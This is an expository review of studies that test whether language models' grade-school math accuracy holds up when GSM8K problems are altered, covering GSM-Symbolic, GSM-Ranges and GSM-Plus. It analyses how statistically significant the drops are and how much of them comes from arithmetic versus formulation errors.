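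Averaging over several sampled answers to each question can also reduce the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between questions from variation between a model's answers to one question, and measures both for many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of two models with one answer per question needs a difference of about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many answers reduces that to between 2 and 4 points. The GSM-Symbolic evaluations used greedy decoding, so they could not average over sampled answers.

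### Evidence from several models together

Models that each give weak evidence may give stronger evidence as a group. Ivanova and colleagues therefore also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the models' changes by size and checks whether the drops outweigh the gains. A pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, or two sizes from one family, are likely to behave alike, so they picked one model per family rather than including all 25. This gave them two groups of seven, one with the largest model from each family and one with the smallest.

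The two-sided p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance were at work) was 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest. The one-sided p-values, which count only drops, were 0.023 and 0.039. This test cannot give very strong evidence with only seven models. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of drops and gains, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016.

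These p-values may also be too small, because models from different families answered the same 100 base problems. If the original numbers happened to make those problems easy, many models would have benefited, and their drops would not be independent evidence. Wang reports that similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The Wilcoxon tests therefore give some evidence that scores really are lower on GSM-Symbolic, but little evidence about the cause.

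### Templates as the unit of evidence

A similar problem arises within a single model's results. GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 problems come from only 100 templates, and a model that solves one instance of a template will probably solve others. Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. *evalci*, a Python library for comparing language models that was described in 2026, includes the same correction.

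The effect is even larger on GSM-Symbolic. If all 5,000 answers were independent, Gemma2-9b's average would have a standard error of 0.6 points. But as an estimate of how well the model would do on new templates of the same kind, the average has a standard error of 2.8 points, because √(0.076/100 + 0.089/5,000) = 0.028. A test of about 210 unrelated problems would be equally precise.

Długosz and colleagues took the clusters into account. They had the result for every question in their rerun, so they could compare base problems with variants of the same template, as Ivanova and colleagues could not. For each language model they fitted a mixed model, a regression in which some terms apply to all the data and others vary by group:

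log[P(correct) / P(wrong)] = a + b × variant + u_t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. "Variant" is 0 for a base problem and 1 for a variant, so b measures how much the change affects the odds. The term u_t, a random intercept, makes each template easier or harder than average. Its effect was large. For Gemma-2-9b-it, u_t had a standard deviation of 3.3, so a template one standard deviation easier than an even-odds template would have a success rate of about 97%.

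The researchers used a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain b was. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and kept all the answers to each template together. Then they refitted the regression. They did this 2,000 times for each model and recorded how often the estimate of b changed sign.

Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop at the 5% level, the count given in the paper's abstract, and none had a significant gain. But 20 tests at this level would produce one false positive on average even if nothing had changed, so the researchers also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. After correction, only Microsoft's Phi-2 still had a significant drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%. The next strongest result, for Phi-3.5-mini, had a corrected p-value of 0.25.

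The other 19 models may also have had real drops. Llama3-8b-instruct's drop of 7.1 points was not significant even before correction, but the 95% interval for its odds ratio (the odds of solving a variant divided by the odds of solving the base problem) ran from 0.21 to 1.07, which is consistent with either a large drop or none. Across all 20 models, the average drop was 5.3 points, and 19 models scored lower on the variants.

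Luck probably does not explain all of that average drop. In the rerun, the models' scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points between sets. If the original problems happened to be easy and every model benefited equally, the average drop would be about 1.8 standard errors, which is already fairly unlikely. The models did not succeed and fail on exactly the same problems, so their average should vary less by chance than this assumes. But such a test cannot distinguish contamination from other systematic differences between the base problems and their variants, such as larger numbers.

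The rerun also revealed variation that none of these standard errors include. Both teams used the same problems, the same eight solved examples and greedy decoding, yet their results for the same models differed considerably:

| Model | Drop in the original study | Drop in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 11.6 | 20.3 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-medium | 6.5 | 2.8 |
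| Mistral-7b-v0.3 | 4.0 | −2.5 |

Długosz and colleagues think the main cause is probably a change in the model files since the original study, which did not record exact versions. Small differences in the prompt, even trailing spaces, may have contributed. The choice of statistical method matters less, but it can determine whether a borderline result is significant. Before adopting the bootstrap, they fitted the regression once for each model and got two more significant results, one from a fit that had not converged properly.

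### Easy and hard instances of one template

The variance formula summarises each template by a single probability, p_t. This is enough to calculate the spread between random sets, but not to explain why a model solves one instance of a template and fails another. The failures might be random, or some instances might be harder than others.

In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) looked for the hard instances of a template. They recorded a model's average internal state during each of its correct responses to about 200 instances, then scored other instances by how far the model's internal state was from the recorded states. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a wrong answer scored higher than a correct one 80% of the time.

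A search program used this score to find harder instances. It started from one problem and changed a single name, number or other detail at a time. After scoring a selection of the results, it kept the 16 that strayed furthest and repeated the process from those, for 15 rounds. All the problems obeyed the template's conditions, so the solution method stayed the same. After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct typically failed all 16 of the kept problems.

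A search that keeps the highest-scoring problems will collect wrong answers even if they occur at random, because the score depends on the model's own response. Comparing the search with random sampling is more informative. Mondorf and colleagues measured accuracy on all the problems the search had explored and on an equal number of random instances from the same templates. Compared with the base problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy was 17.6 points lower on the explored problems and 9.7 points lower on the random ones. For Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, the drops were 9.0 and 2.2 points. If failures were unpredictable, small changes to a hard instance would produce problems of only average difficulty, and the explored problems would be no harder than the random ones. They were harder, so difficulty must depend partly on the details that fill in the template.

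Models differ in how much these details affect their performance. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct dropped only 2.3 points on the explored problems. When the researchers divided each template's explored problems into 20 groups by score, this model stayed above 80% accuracy up to the sixteenth group, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell below 80% at the tenth. In the hardest group, the 70B model solved 42% of the problems and the 8B model solved 11%.

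The tests of GSM-Symbolic's accuracy drops treat each original problem as a random instance of its template, but a person wrote the original and chose numbers to suit the story. In the toy template, the original total and answer are below the ranges the program draws from. If people tend to choose easier details than the program does, models will score lower on the variants even if no model has seen the originals, and using more templates will not remove the difference.

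## Wrong expression or wrong sum: splitting the drop into stages

When the numbers in a problem change, a model can set up the wrong expression or make an arithmetic mistake. Długosz and colleagues give an example of a response with both errors. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 received an instance of the toy template with 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, for which the correct answer is 90. It added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. Then it subtracted 238 from 158, rather than 158 from 238, and got −80. It ended its response by stating that the problem contained an error.

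The wrong total is a calculation error, and the reversed subtraction is a formulation error. The ending is an answer-format error because it gives no number to mark. A model can also misread a problem by attaching a number to the wrong thing, which researchers call a binding error. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) gives an example in which a pair of boots costs a stated amount more than two pairs of heels together. The model found the price of the heels correctly, but then added that price to itself instead of the stated difference. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) sorts errors on GSM8K similarly, into false premises, false rules, calculator errors and format errors.

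A model can get a calculation wrong even when the reasoning leading up to it is intact. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an edit to a model's weights that damaged arithmetic in particular. On one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same working as before and got only the calculation wrong, although other responses changed more.

### Four versions of each problem

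Cheng and colleagues measured formulation and calculation separately by giving models four versions of each GSM8K problem. They tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. GPT-4o-mini wrote the symbolic versions and graded the symbolic answers. Its grades matched human grades on 94% of 120 samples.

The last column of the table shows how many points Llama-3 8B and the three largest Qwen2.5 models gained on average when they could write a chain of thought first.

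| Version | Question | Correct response | Gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng earns $12 an hour. How much does she earn in 50 minutes? | 10 | 62.8 |
| Calculation only | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 | 58.7 |
| Numerical expression | Same as the original | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 |
| Symbolic expression | Weng earns $x an hour. How much does she earn in y minutes? | x × (y/60) | 6.7 |

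Without written working, the models were consistently better at producing the expression than at calculating its value. Llama-3 8B gave a correct symbolic expression for 45.7% of problems and Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8%. Written working helped the models far more with calculating values than with writing expressions. Higher starting scores left less room for improvement on expressions, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Llama-3 8B gained only 11.0 of a possible 54 points on them.

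The design assumes that solving a problem requires formulating it, which would mean a model cannot solve more problems than it can formulate. But with written working, Llama-3 8B gained 64.8 points on the original problems, so it must have solved at least 64.8% of them, while its symbolic score rose only to 56.7%. The symbolic test therefore seems to underestimate what this model can formulate. One likely reason is that a model that writes out its working can solve a problem one step at a time without producing the whole expression. Letters may also be harder for it to handle than numbers. Cheng and colleagues also mention possible data leakage, which would raise scores on the original wording but not on the symbolic one.

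Cheng and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops on changed problems may come mainly from arithmetic. Their experiment makes this plausible for models that answer at once, and they also found signs of separate formulation and calculation stages inside such models. The experiment is much weaker evidence about GSM-Symbolic, where the models wrote out their working. A model that must answer immediately has to evaluate an expression such as 4 × 2 × 12 ÷ 16 without writing down intermediate results. With a chain of thought, it can do this in small steps, writing 8, then 96, then 6. The gain of 58.7 points shows how much of the difficulty this removes. Since written working mostly removes the arithmetic bottleneck, that bottleneck may not explain a drop that occurs when models write out their working. The four-way test also did not compare base problems with variants, so it did not split an accuracy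 drop into stages.

### Larger numbers

A more direct reason to suspect arithmetic is that GSM-Symbolic's numbers are larger than those in its base problems. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much this could lower accuracy on the toy template. They gave Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B-Instruct thousands of plain additions, such as 147 + 562, and fitted a regression that predicted accuracy from the number of digits and the number of carries. They then applied the regression to the three sums the toy problem requires, once with the template's ranges and once with smaller ranges that include Sophie's original numbers.

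For Phi-3.5-mini, the predicted chance of getting all three sums right was 86.6% with the smaller ranges and 82.1% with the template's ranges. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two figures were 99.0% and 98.2%, so the same change in range would hardly matter.

This calculation covers a single template, whose ranges are known to exclude the original problem. It also assumes that a model adds as badly within a worked solution as it does when given a bare sum. That looks doubtful for Phi-3.5-mini, which solved 88.0% of the base problems, more than the 86.6% that arithmetic alone would allow on the toy template with easy numbers.

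Długosz and colleagues approached the question statistically, using all 100 templates. They gave each problem a digit load, which is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text. Sophie's problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, has a load of 5.1. The instance with 47, 63, 25 and 250 has a load of 7.3. They then added the load to their regression:

log[P(correct) / P(wrong)] = a + b × variant + c × load + u_t

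Here c measures the effect of larger numbers, and b measures the difference between base problems and variants that remains after controlling for number size. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74. At that rate, going from Sophie's problem to the other instance would roughly halve the odds.

The researchers fitted this second regression to the eight models whose drops had been significant before correction for multiple tests. The drop was no longer significant in four of them (Phi-3.5-mini, gemma-2b, gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1) but remained significant in phi-2, gemma-2-9b, Mathstral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

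The estimated drop did not disappear in the models where it lost significance, though. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio for variants against base problems moved from 0.33 to 0.59, which removed about half the effect on the log scale. Gemma-2b's moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, so the adjustment mainly moved an already uncertain estimate past the significance threshold. For gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B, the estimated drop became slightly larger.

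Digit load is also a crude measure of difficulty. *VarBench* (2024), another benchmark that changes the numbers in GSM8K problems, includes a case in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct could take 40% off a price but failed when the discount became 59%. Both numbers have two digits and their loads are nearly equal, but the second calculation is much harder.

### The equations in the written working

Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that arithmetic errors could not explain the drop. Their best evidence is that the share of correct equations in Gemma2-9b-it's responses fell only from 98.9% on GSM8K to 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Much of that change came from equations with three-digit results, which are more common in GSM-Symbolic. Accuracy on these fell from 99.3% to 97.6%, while accuracy on equations with one- and two-digit results barely changed.

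Over four independent steps, that difference accounts for only about 2 points of the model's drop of nearly 8. Even if every problem took eight steps, the most that GSM8K problems need, it would account for only 4.3 points. If errors tend to occur together in the same responses, it would account for even less.

The size of the drop is uncertain, though. In the rerun by Długosz and colleagues it was only 3.4 points, and 2 points would be more than half of that. The count also misses any calculation the model did without writing an equals sign, and it covers only one model, which was rather good at arithmetic for its size.

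### Sorting errors by type

A better method is to check whether each wrong response would have been right with its arithmetic corrected. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this for 250 GSM8K templates and six models, all of which wrote out their working. They generated 1,000 variants of each template with numbers from 1 to 99 and another 1,000 with numbers from 1 to 9,999. A larger language model then replaced the numbers in each response with the template's variables. If the resulting expression was correct, the researchers classified the mistake as a calculation error. Otherwise, they classified it as a reasoning error.

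On average, the models failed 13.2% of the base problems and 32.0% of the variants with numbers up to 99. Calculation errors rose from 3.3% to 17.9% of responses, and reasoning errors from 9.9% to 14.1%. Calculation errors therefore account for 14.6 points of the 18.8-point drop in accuracy, or 78%. With numbers up to 9,999, calculation errors reached 44.8% and reasoning errors 19.2%.

That is nearly the opposite of what the equations from Gemma2-9b-it suggest, and the choice of numbers probably explains most of the disagreement. A random number from 1 to 99 usually has two digits, while about half the numbers in GSM8K have one, although Yang and colleagues describe the ranges as similar. In one base problem, Fabian buys 5 kg of apples at $2 a kilogram, but a variant could have him buy 87 kg at $64 a kilogram, for a total of $5,568.

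The base problems also came from GSM8K's training set, which developers are free to train on. A model that remembers a worked solution can answer the base problem without calculating, but it has to calculate when the numbers change. Some of the new calculation errors could therefore result from memorisation. The sorting is also imperfect, because the conversion to variables succeeded about 90% of the time in a pilot test, and a failed conversion would usually look like a reasoning error. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) adds that "reasoning error" covers several different failures.

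Shrestha and colleagues controlled the size of the numbers more closely. Their program, GSM-Ranges, starts from 100 GSM8K test problems that involve only whole numbers and no division. At the first level, it replaces each number with another that has the same number of digits. At five further levels, it draws numbers from increasingly high ranges, the last being 1 million to 10 million. When a problem multiplies two quantities, the program enlarges only one of them to keep the product manageable. Each level has 5,000 problems.

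To sort the errors, the researchers had GPT-4o translate each wrong response into a Python program that followed the same steps, then ran the program. If it produced the right answer, the original response had a non-logical error, nearly always in arithmetic but occasionally in copying a long number. If the answer was still wrong, the error was logical. They gave GPT-4o a list of the problem's numbers but not the problem itself, because it tended to repair faulty logic when given the question. The researchers checked 200 cases by hand and agreed with 197 of the labels.

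The table gives logical errors first and non-logical errors second, as percentages of all responses. The bottom row is the mean across all nine models in the main experiment.

| Model | Base problems | Same number of digits | 100 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 / 3 | 24.3 / 3.6 | 30.9 / 14.7 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 / 2 | 14.5 / 1.9 | 17.0 / 25.1 | 19.4 / 68.8 |
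| Phi-3 Mini | 10 / 1 | 7.7 / 0.5 | 9.1 / 6.2 | 12.2 / 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 / 0 | 5.0 / 0.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 | 9.9 / 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 / 0 | 5.1 / 0.1 | 6.9 / 0.8 | 5.3 / 5.2 |
| Mean of nine | 11.9 / 2.4 | 13.4 / 2.5 | 16.6 / 11.8 | 20.0 / 34.0 |

When the new numbers had as many digits as the old ones, accuracy fell by only about 1.5 points on average, all from logical errors. With only 100 base problems, a difference that small could be chance. Gemma 2 2B's logical errors rose by 6 points, which Shrestha and colleagues read as a possible sign of contamination, but Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini made fewer logical errors than on the base problems. Accuracy fell another 12.6 points when the new numbers were between 100 and 1,000, with about three quarters of that drop from non-logical errors.

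Ivanova and colleagues predicted that arithmetic errors would spoil 13.4% of Phi-3.5-mini's answers to the toy problem even with small numbers. Its close relative Phi-3 Mini made purely non-logical errors in 0.5% of responses at the first level, and errors of any kind in 8.2%. Plain additions therefore seem to be a poor guide to how often such a model makes arithmetic errors in written working. The estimated difference between the two number ranges is more plausible, since Phi-3 Mini's non-logical errors rose by 5.7 points when the numbers grew to between 100 and 1,000.

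More surprisingly, logical errors increased with number size, although the correct method stayed the same. In one problem, Finn sees some tadpoles come out of hiding and others hide under a rock. When the numbers were in the millions, a model added the tadpoles that had hidden instead of subtracting them. Shrestha and colleagues found no consistent pattern in these errors, but suspect that they occur because large numbers are rare in the problems that models train on. The stories also become absurd at this scale (one baby receives more than 8 million outfits from a friend), which may contribute to the errors.

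Larger numbers seem to make the models less likely to use the right method, but not unable to use it. The researchers sampled up to 48 responses from each of four models on each of 100 problems and checked whether at least one used correct logic. With a single response, Gemma 2 2B used correct logic on 74 problems at the first level and 59 at the last. With 48 responses, the counts were 92 and 94. Some of those successes may be lucky, since the numbers in a short problem can be combined in only so many ways.

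The effect had also disappeared in a stronger model by early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes long chains of thought, made 4 to 6 logical errors per 100 problems at every level and at most 2 errors of other kinds. It wrote more as the numbers grew, averaging 253 tokens on the base problems and 580 at the last level.

Shrestha and colleagues also report that models did much better on sums they had got wrong in word problems when given those sums alone, and conclude that the surrounding text makes arithmetic harder. But they retested only failures, and a model that errs partly at random will improve on any set of past failures. A fair test would also include sums the models had got right, to see how many they get wrong in isolation.

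### Confounder or part of the effect

Whether number size should count against a model depends on what the test is for. If the test is meant to detect memorised items, number size is a confounder, because larger numbers would lower the score even of a model that had never seen GSM8K. Keeping the numbers close in size to those in the original problems controls for this, as the first level of GSM-Ranges roughly does. If the test is meant to predict how a model will perform on people's own problems, whatever numbers they contain, the drop from larger numbers is part of what it should measure.

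It is harder to decide whether to adjust for number size when a test is meant to measure reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues, like Długosz and colleagues, regard calculation as mechanical and would leave it out of reasoning, which favors adjusting. But GSM-Ranges shows that larger numbers also lead models to choose the wrong operations, and a regression that adjusts for digit load removes those errors along with the wrong sums. The four models whose drops were no longer significant after this adjustment may therefore have had trouble setting up the expression as well as calculating it. Only sorting the responses by type of error, or taking the arithmetic away from the model, can separate the two.

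### Letting Python do the sums

Długosz and colleagues rewrote the prompt's eight solved examples in four ways and retested the eight models with significant drops. One version only reworded the solutions. A structured version listed the given quantities under their own heading, then the quantity to find, then the solution. In the other two, one plain and one structured, the examples were short Python functions. The model wrote a similar function and a computer ran it, so the model chose the operations but did not do the arithmetic.

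The table shows accuracy on the base problems and then on the variants, in percent.

| Model | Standard | Reworded | Structured | Python | Structured Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60 → 39.7 | 45 → 37.0 | 63 → 46.0 | 63 → 66.6 | 66 → 63.8 |
| gemma-2b | 19 → 12.0 | 21 → 10.9 | 12 → 14.5 | 14 → 13.4 | 16 → 13.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 → 47.4 | 21 → 16.6 | 16 → 13.2 | 48 → 55.1 | 49 → 49.9 |
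| Mathstral-7B | 82 → 75.1 | 73 → 68.7 | 78 → 77.7 | 75 → 78.9 | 78 → 79.6 |

The result is clearest for phi-2, whose drop persisted in all three formats that used ordinary language and almost vanished when Python did the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning was largely sound but its arithmetic was weak. Part of its drop with the standard prompt may come from the format, since phi-2 left many answers empty only with that prompt. The two structured formats avoid this problem, and switching from the ordinary-language one to the Python one raised accuracy by 3 points on the base problems and 18 on the variants.

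Phi-2 hardly needed help with the sums in the base problems, possibly because the numbers were smaller. But with the structured prompt, the drop remained large and significant even after adjustment for digit load. Another possible reason is that phi-2 had already seen these problems and remembered the results. In that case, its drop would come from both contamination and weak arithmetic, because the remembered results would have hidden the weak arithmetic until the numbers changed.

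Długosz and colleagues suggest that fragile binding explains gemma-2b's drop, because the drop disappeared when the prompt made the model list the quantities first. The scores support this only weakly. Compared with the reworded prompt, the structured one closed the gap mainly by lowering accuracy on the base problems by 9 points, while accuracy on the variants rose by less than 4. The model also solves only 12 problems out of 100, which is too few to support much interpretation.

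Llama-3-8B's main difficulty was with the format. Its accuracy on the base problems fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded prompt and to 16% with the structured one, and many of its answers were empty. Since the model can solve 55% of these problems, the 16% score measures something other than mathematical ability. The researchers compare the model to a person who tries to do two tasks at once and fails at both.

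Mathstral-7B and gemma-2-9b had significant drops only with the standard prompt, and these drops remained after adjusting for digit load. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues found was that the two models were reproducing patterns learned from their training data. For Mathstral, the structured prompt lowered accuracy on the base problems by 4 points and raised it on the variants by 2.6, which is consistent with the standard wording having helped it recall the originals. The researchers acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to format could produce the same pattern, and that distinguishing the two explanations would require much smaller changes to the prompt.

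## GSM-Plus: eight kinds of change to the same problem

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) appeared eight months before GSM-Symbolic. It changed each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems in eight ways, including rewording the problem, reversing it and removing a fact needed to solve it. This produced 10,552 variants, one of each type for each original problem.

### Janet's eggs

Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. Li and colleagues use this problem to illustrate all eight changes:

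| Change | Janet's problem becomes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number substitution | 20 eggs; she eats five, bakes with six and charges $3 | 27 |
| Added digits | 1,600 eggs; she bakes with 400 | 2,394 |
| Decimals or fractions | "Three" becomes 1/4, and $2 becomes $2.50 | 20, if she eats a quarter of the eggs |
| Added operation | She also uses two eggs for a hair mask | 14 |
| Reversed operation | She makes $18 a day; what does each egg cost? | 2 |
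| Rewording | The same facts in new sentences | 18 |
| Distractor | She feeds two eggs to her parrot, and a neighbour replaces them | 18 |
| Missing condition | The number of eggs laid is gone | None |

Problems with substituted numbers, added digits or new wording can still be solved by subtracting twice and then multiplying. The distractor doesn't change this method either, although a solver may subtract the parrot's two eggs and add two back. The problem with an added operation requires a third subtraction. The reversed problem describes the same relationships but ends in a division, 18 ÷ 9. When the egg count is missing, the right response is to say that the problem has no answer.

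Converting numbers to decimals or fractions can add a step or change only the notation. If Janet eats a quarter of her eggs, the solver has the extra step of working out 16 × 1/4. In another base problem, Paul has 52 marbles, gets 28 more and loses 1/4 of them. In the variant, these numbers become 52.0, 28.0 and 0.25, and the answer is still 60.

We can expect equal scores only where the original method still works. Li and colleagues argue that their changes don't alter the problems' inherent difficulty, because people did as well on the variants as on the originals. Their human results only partly support this. People solved 96.8% of the base problems and every variant they tried of six types, but only 87.5% of the variants with an added operation. The researchers also drew only 50 base problems, and some of these figures probably rest on fewer answers, since 87.5% of 50 is not a whole number.

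### Drafts by GPT-4, corrections by people

GPT-4 drafted each variant and its answer. Five people who had passed a trial on 24 variants then checked the drafts and revised 18.85% of them. They left 97% of the reworded problems unchanged, compared with 76% of those with added operations and only 30% of the reversed ones. At least three people checked a sample of 1,000 variants and agreed 90% of the time. Since most drafts were acceptable, much of that agreement could be due to chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was a moderate 0.57, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

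At least one ambiguous variant remains in the dataset. In the base problem, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit and another 67 scattered about. In the variant, a bird eats 15 raspberries from one cluster and a squirrel takes away 3 clusters. The official answer is 112, which assumes that the squirrel left the bird's cluster behind. If the squirrel took that cluster, 127 raspberries remain. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 45, which is wrong on either reading because it leaves out the scattered fruit.

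GPT-4, which drafted the variants, was also one of the models tested. It solved 87.4% of its own drafts and 85.6% of the corrected variants, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that using GPT-4 as the writer introduced little bias. But about four fifths of the corrected set is still GPT-4's own text, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against bias.

### Accuracy by type

The researchers tested 25 models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, LLaMA-2 and many models with extra training in mathematics. Some wrote their working in words, and others wrote programs. The project page, *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Evaluating the Robustness of LLMs*, lists accuracy for each type of change for 24 of the models, and the table gives the resulting drops in percentage points. MetaMath-7B and ToRA-7B are both based on LLaMA-2, but MetaMath works in words and ToRA combines words with programs.

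| Change | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | MetaMath-7B | ToRA-7B | Mean of 24 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| Added digits | 2.8 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Number substitution | 3.5 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Decimals or fractions | 4.3 | 11.3 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 13.3 |
| Distractor | 2.5 | 11.4 | 30.0 | 41.5 | 21.4 |
| Reversed operation | 9.6 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
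| Added operation | 13.8 | 25.1 | 35.8 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| Missing condition | 25.8 | 26.3 | 61.5 | 67.5 | 54.3 |

Rewording the problems barely lowered accuracy, so these models did not depend on GSM8K's exact sentences. They may still have memorized the answers, which rewording does not change.

Distractors do not change the answer or the calculation needed to reach it, so harder arithmetic cannot explain a 21-point drop. More likely, models use information they should ignore. In one problem, Sophia gives Jack a fifth of her $100 and then buys herself a book, and MAmmoTH-13B's program subtracts the book's price from Jack's money.

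Decimals and fractions can make models set up a problem incorrectly as well as miscalculate. In the problem about Paul's marbles, the computer did the arithmetic correctly, but SEGO-13B had written a program that subtracted 0.25, a quarter of one marble, instead of a quarter of all the marbles.

Reversed problems mostly reuse the original numbers, so number size is unlikely to be the cause of the drop in accuracy on them. In one problem that GPT-4 got wrong, Carla has enough flour left for 2.5 dozen cookies. GPT-4 rounded this down to 2 dozen and answered 24 instead of 30.

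Adding an operation should slightly lower even a sound solver's accuracy. If GPT-4's 93.3% came from three equally reliable steps, a fourth and a fifth would each lower it by about 2 points, but its accuracy fell by 13.8 points. The new steps may have been harder than the old ones, or ambiguous like the squirrel's clusters, and GPT-4 may also have relied partly on memory for the base problems. We can't distinguish these explanations from the drop alone.

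The drops for missing conditions are the largest and the hardest to interpret. The researchers marked a response correct only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "does not specify" or "cannot determine", so a model that pointed out the missing information in different wording got no credit. A model that answers with a program has little chance to point it out, and nine of the eleven program-writing models scored zero.

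Telling GPT-3.5-Turbo that it could reject a problem helped it handle missing conditions. Li and colleagues devised a prompt that made the model alternate between setting a small goal and doing the calculation for it, and told it to answer "None" if a problem had no valid answer. On a sample of 120 base problems and their 960 variants, accuracy on the variants with missing conditions rose from 40.8% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt to 54.2%. That increase accounts for nearly two thirds of the new prompt's gain across all the variants. Accuracy on the base problems also rose, so the drop from base problems to variants stayed at about 11 points. The team also compared four established prompting methods on four models, and none closed the gap.

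### Same digits or more digits

Number substitution replaces a number with another of the same length, so comparing it with adding digits should show the effect of larger numbers. But the models lost slightly less with added digits (4.7 points) than with substitution (5.5 points).

The result depends on whether a model does the arithmetic itself or writes a program to do it. All 11 program-writing models did better with added digits than with substituted numbers, by 2.8 points on average, while the 13 that calculate in words did 0.8 points worse. A difference in this direction makes sense, but the effect is tiny compared with the rise in calculation errors that Yang and colleagues found with larger numbers.

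The choice of digits probably explains the difference. In Janet's problem, the variant with added digits adds only zeros, changing 16 to 1,600 and "four" to 400, and 1,600 − 3 − 400 is not much harder than 16 − 3 − 4. It leaves the other two numbers unchanged, whereas substitution changes all four, so the two types differ in more than number size. Yang and colleagues' templates avoid this by giving the same variables random values, whether small or large.

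When numbers were substituted, the program-writing models lost 6.4 points and the other models lost 4.7. A computer did the arithmetic for the program-writing models, so calculation errors are very unlikely to explain their drop. Possible explanations include familiarity with GSM8K, faulty variants, and new numbers that no longer suit the story.

### What a single average hides

MetaMath-7B and ToRA-7B solved nearly the same share of base problems (66.7% and 67.5%), and their accuracy fell by similar amounts on average (22.3 and 23.9 points). But ToRA lost 11.5 points more than MetaMath on distractors and 9 more on reversed problems, while MetaMath lost more on added digits. ToRA writes programs, which would explain its advantage with digits. MetaMath's advantage on reversed problems probably comes from its training data, which included problems in which a known number had been made the unknown.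 The 13-billion-parameter MetaMath also has an advantage over its rivals on reversed problems, though the 70-billion-parameter one does not. A small drop on one type of change can therefore reflect practice with that type.

GPT-4's score drops by 7.7 points on average, but the drop varies widely by type of change. It averages 11.7 points for added and reversed operations and 2.5 for the other five answerable types, and it reaches 25.8 for missing conditions. Across the 24 models, missing conditions alone account for more than a third of the average drop.

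Even for a single type of change, the drop in accuracy is a net figure, because models solve some variants after failing the base problem. Li and colleagues also report how often a model solved both problems in a pair, so we can calculate how often it solved only one. GPT-4 solved only the base problem in 11.7% of pairs and only the variant in 4.0%. Counting just the first group would overstate how much the changes lowered its accuracy.

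### One variant of each type

GSM-Plus has 1,319 base problems, compared with 100 in GSM-Symbolic, so it can detect small drops much more easily. GPT-4's 3.5-point drop on problems with substituted numbers is about three standard errors.

Templates give better control over almost everything else. If a model fails the only reversed version of a problem, the cause may be the reversal or that particular rewrite. Fifty instances of a template would show whether the failure recurs. A program can also check every instance, whereas GSM-Plus relies on a person to notice ambiguities such as the clusters in the squirrel problem. Templates can also keep producing new instances, while a fixed set can itself end up in training data, as Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GSM-SEM*.

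A mistake in a template can also spoil many of the problems generated from it, whereas a careless rewrite in GSM-Plus spoils only one. For example, Singh and colleagues found GSM-Symbolic problems in which someone catches four or six cod but the text gives the weights of only three.

### Equivalent expressions

*GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) replaces numbers in GSM8K problems with equivalent but less obvious expressions. For example, a problem could give Janet 2⁴ eggs instead of 16. The answer and the original steps stay the same, but the solver has to evaluate the expression first.

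The models tested had 7 to 72 billion parameters. Models specialised in mathematics kept most of their accuracy, while general-purpose models lost a lot. On the altered problems, models of about 7 billion parameters did about as well as people. Those with more than 70 billion did better than people and were less affected by the change, so models are not alone in doing worse on these problems.

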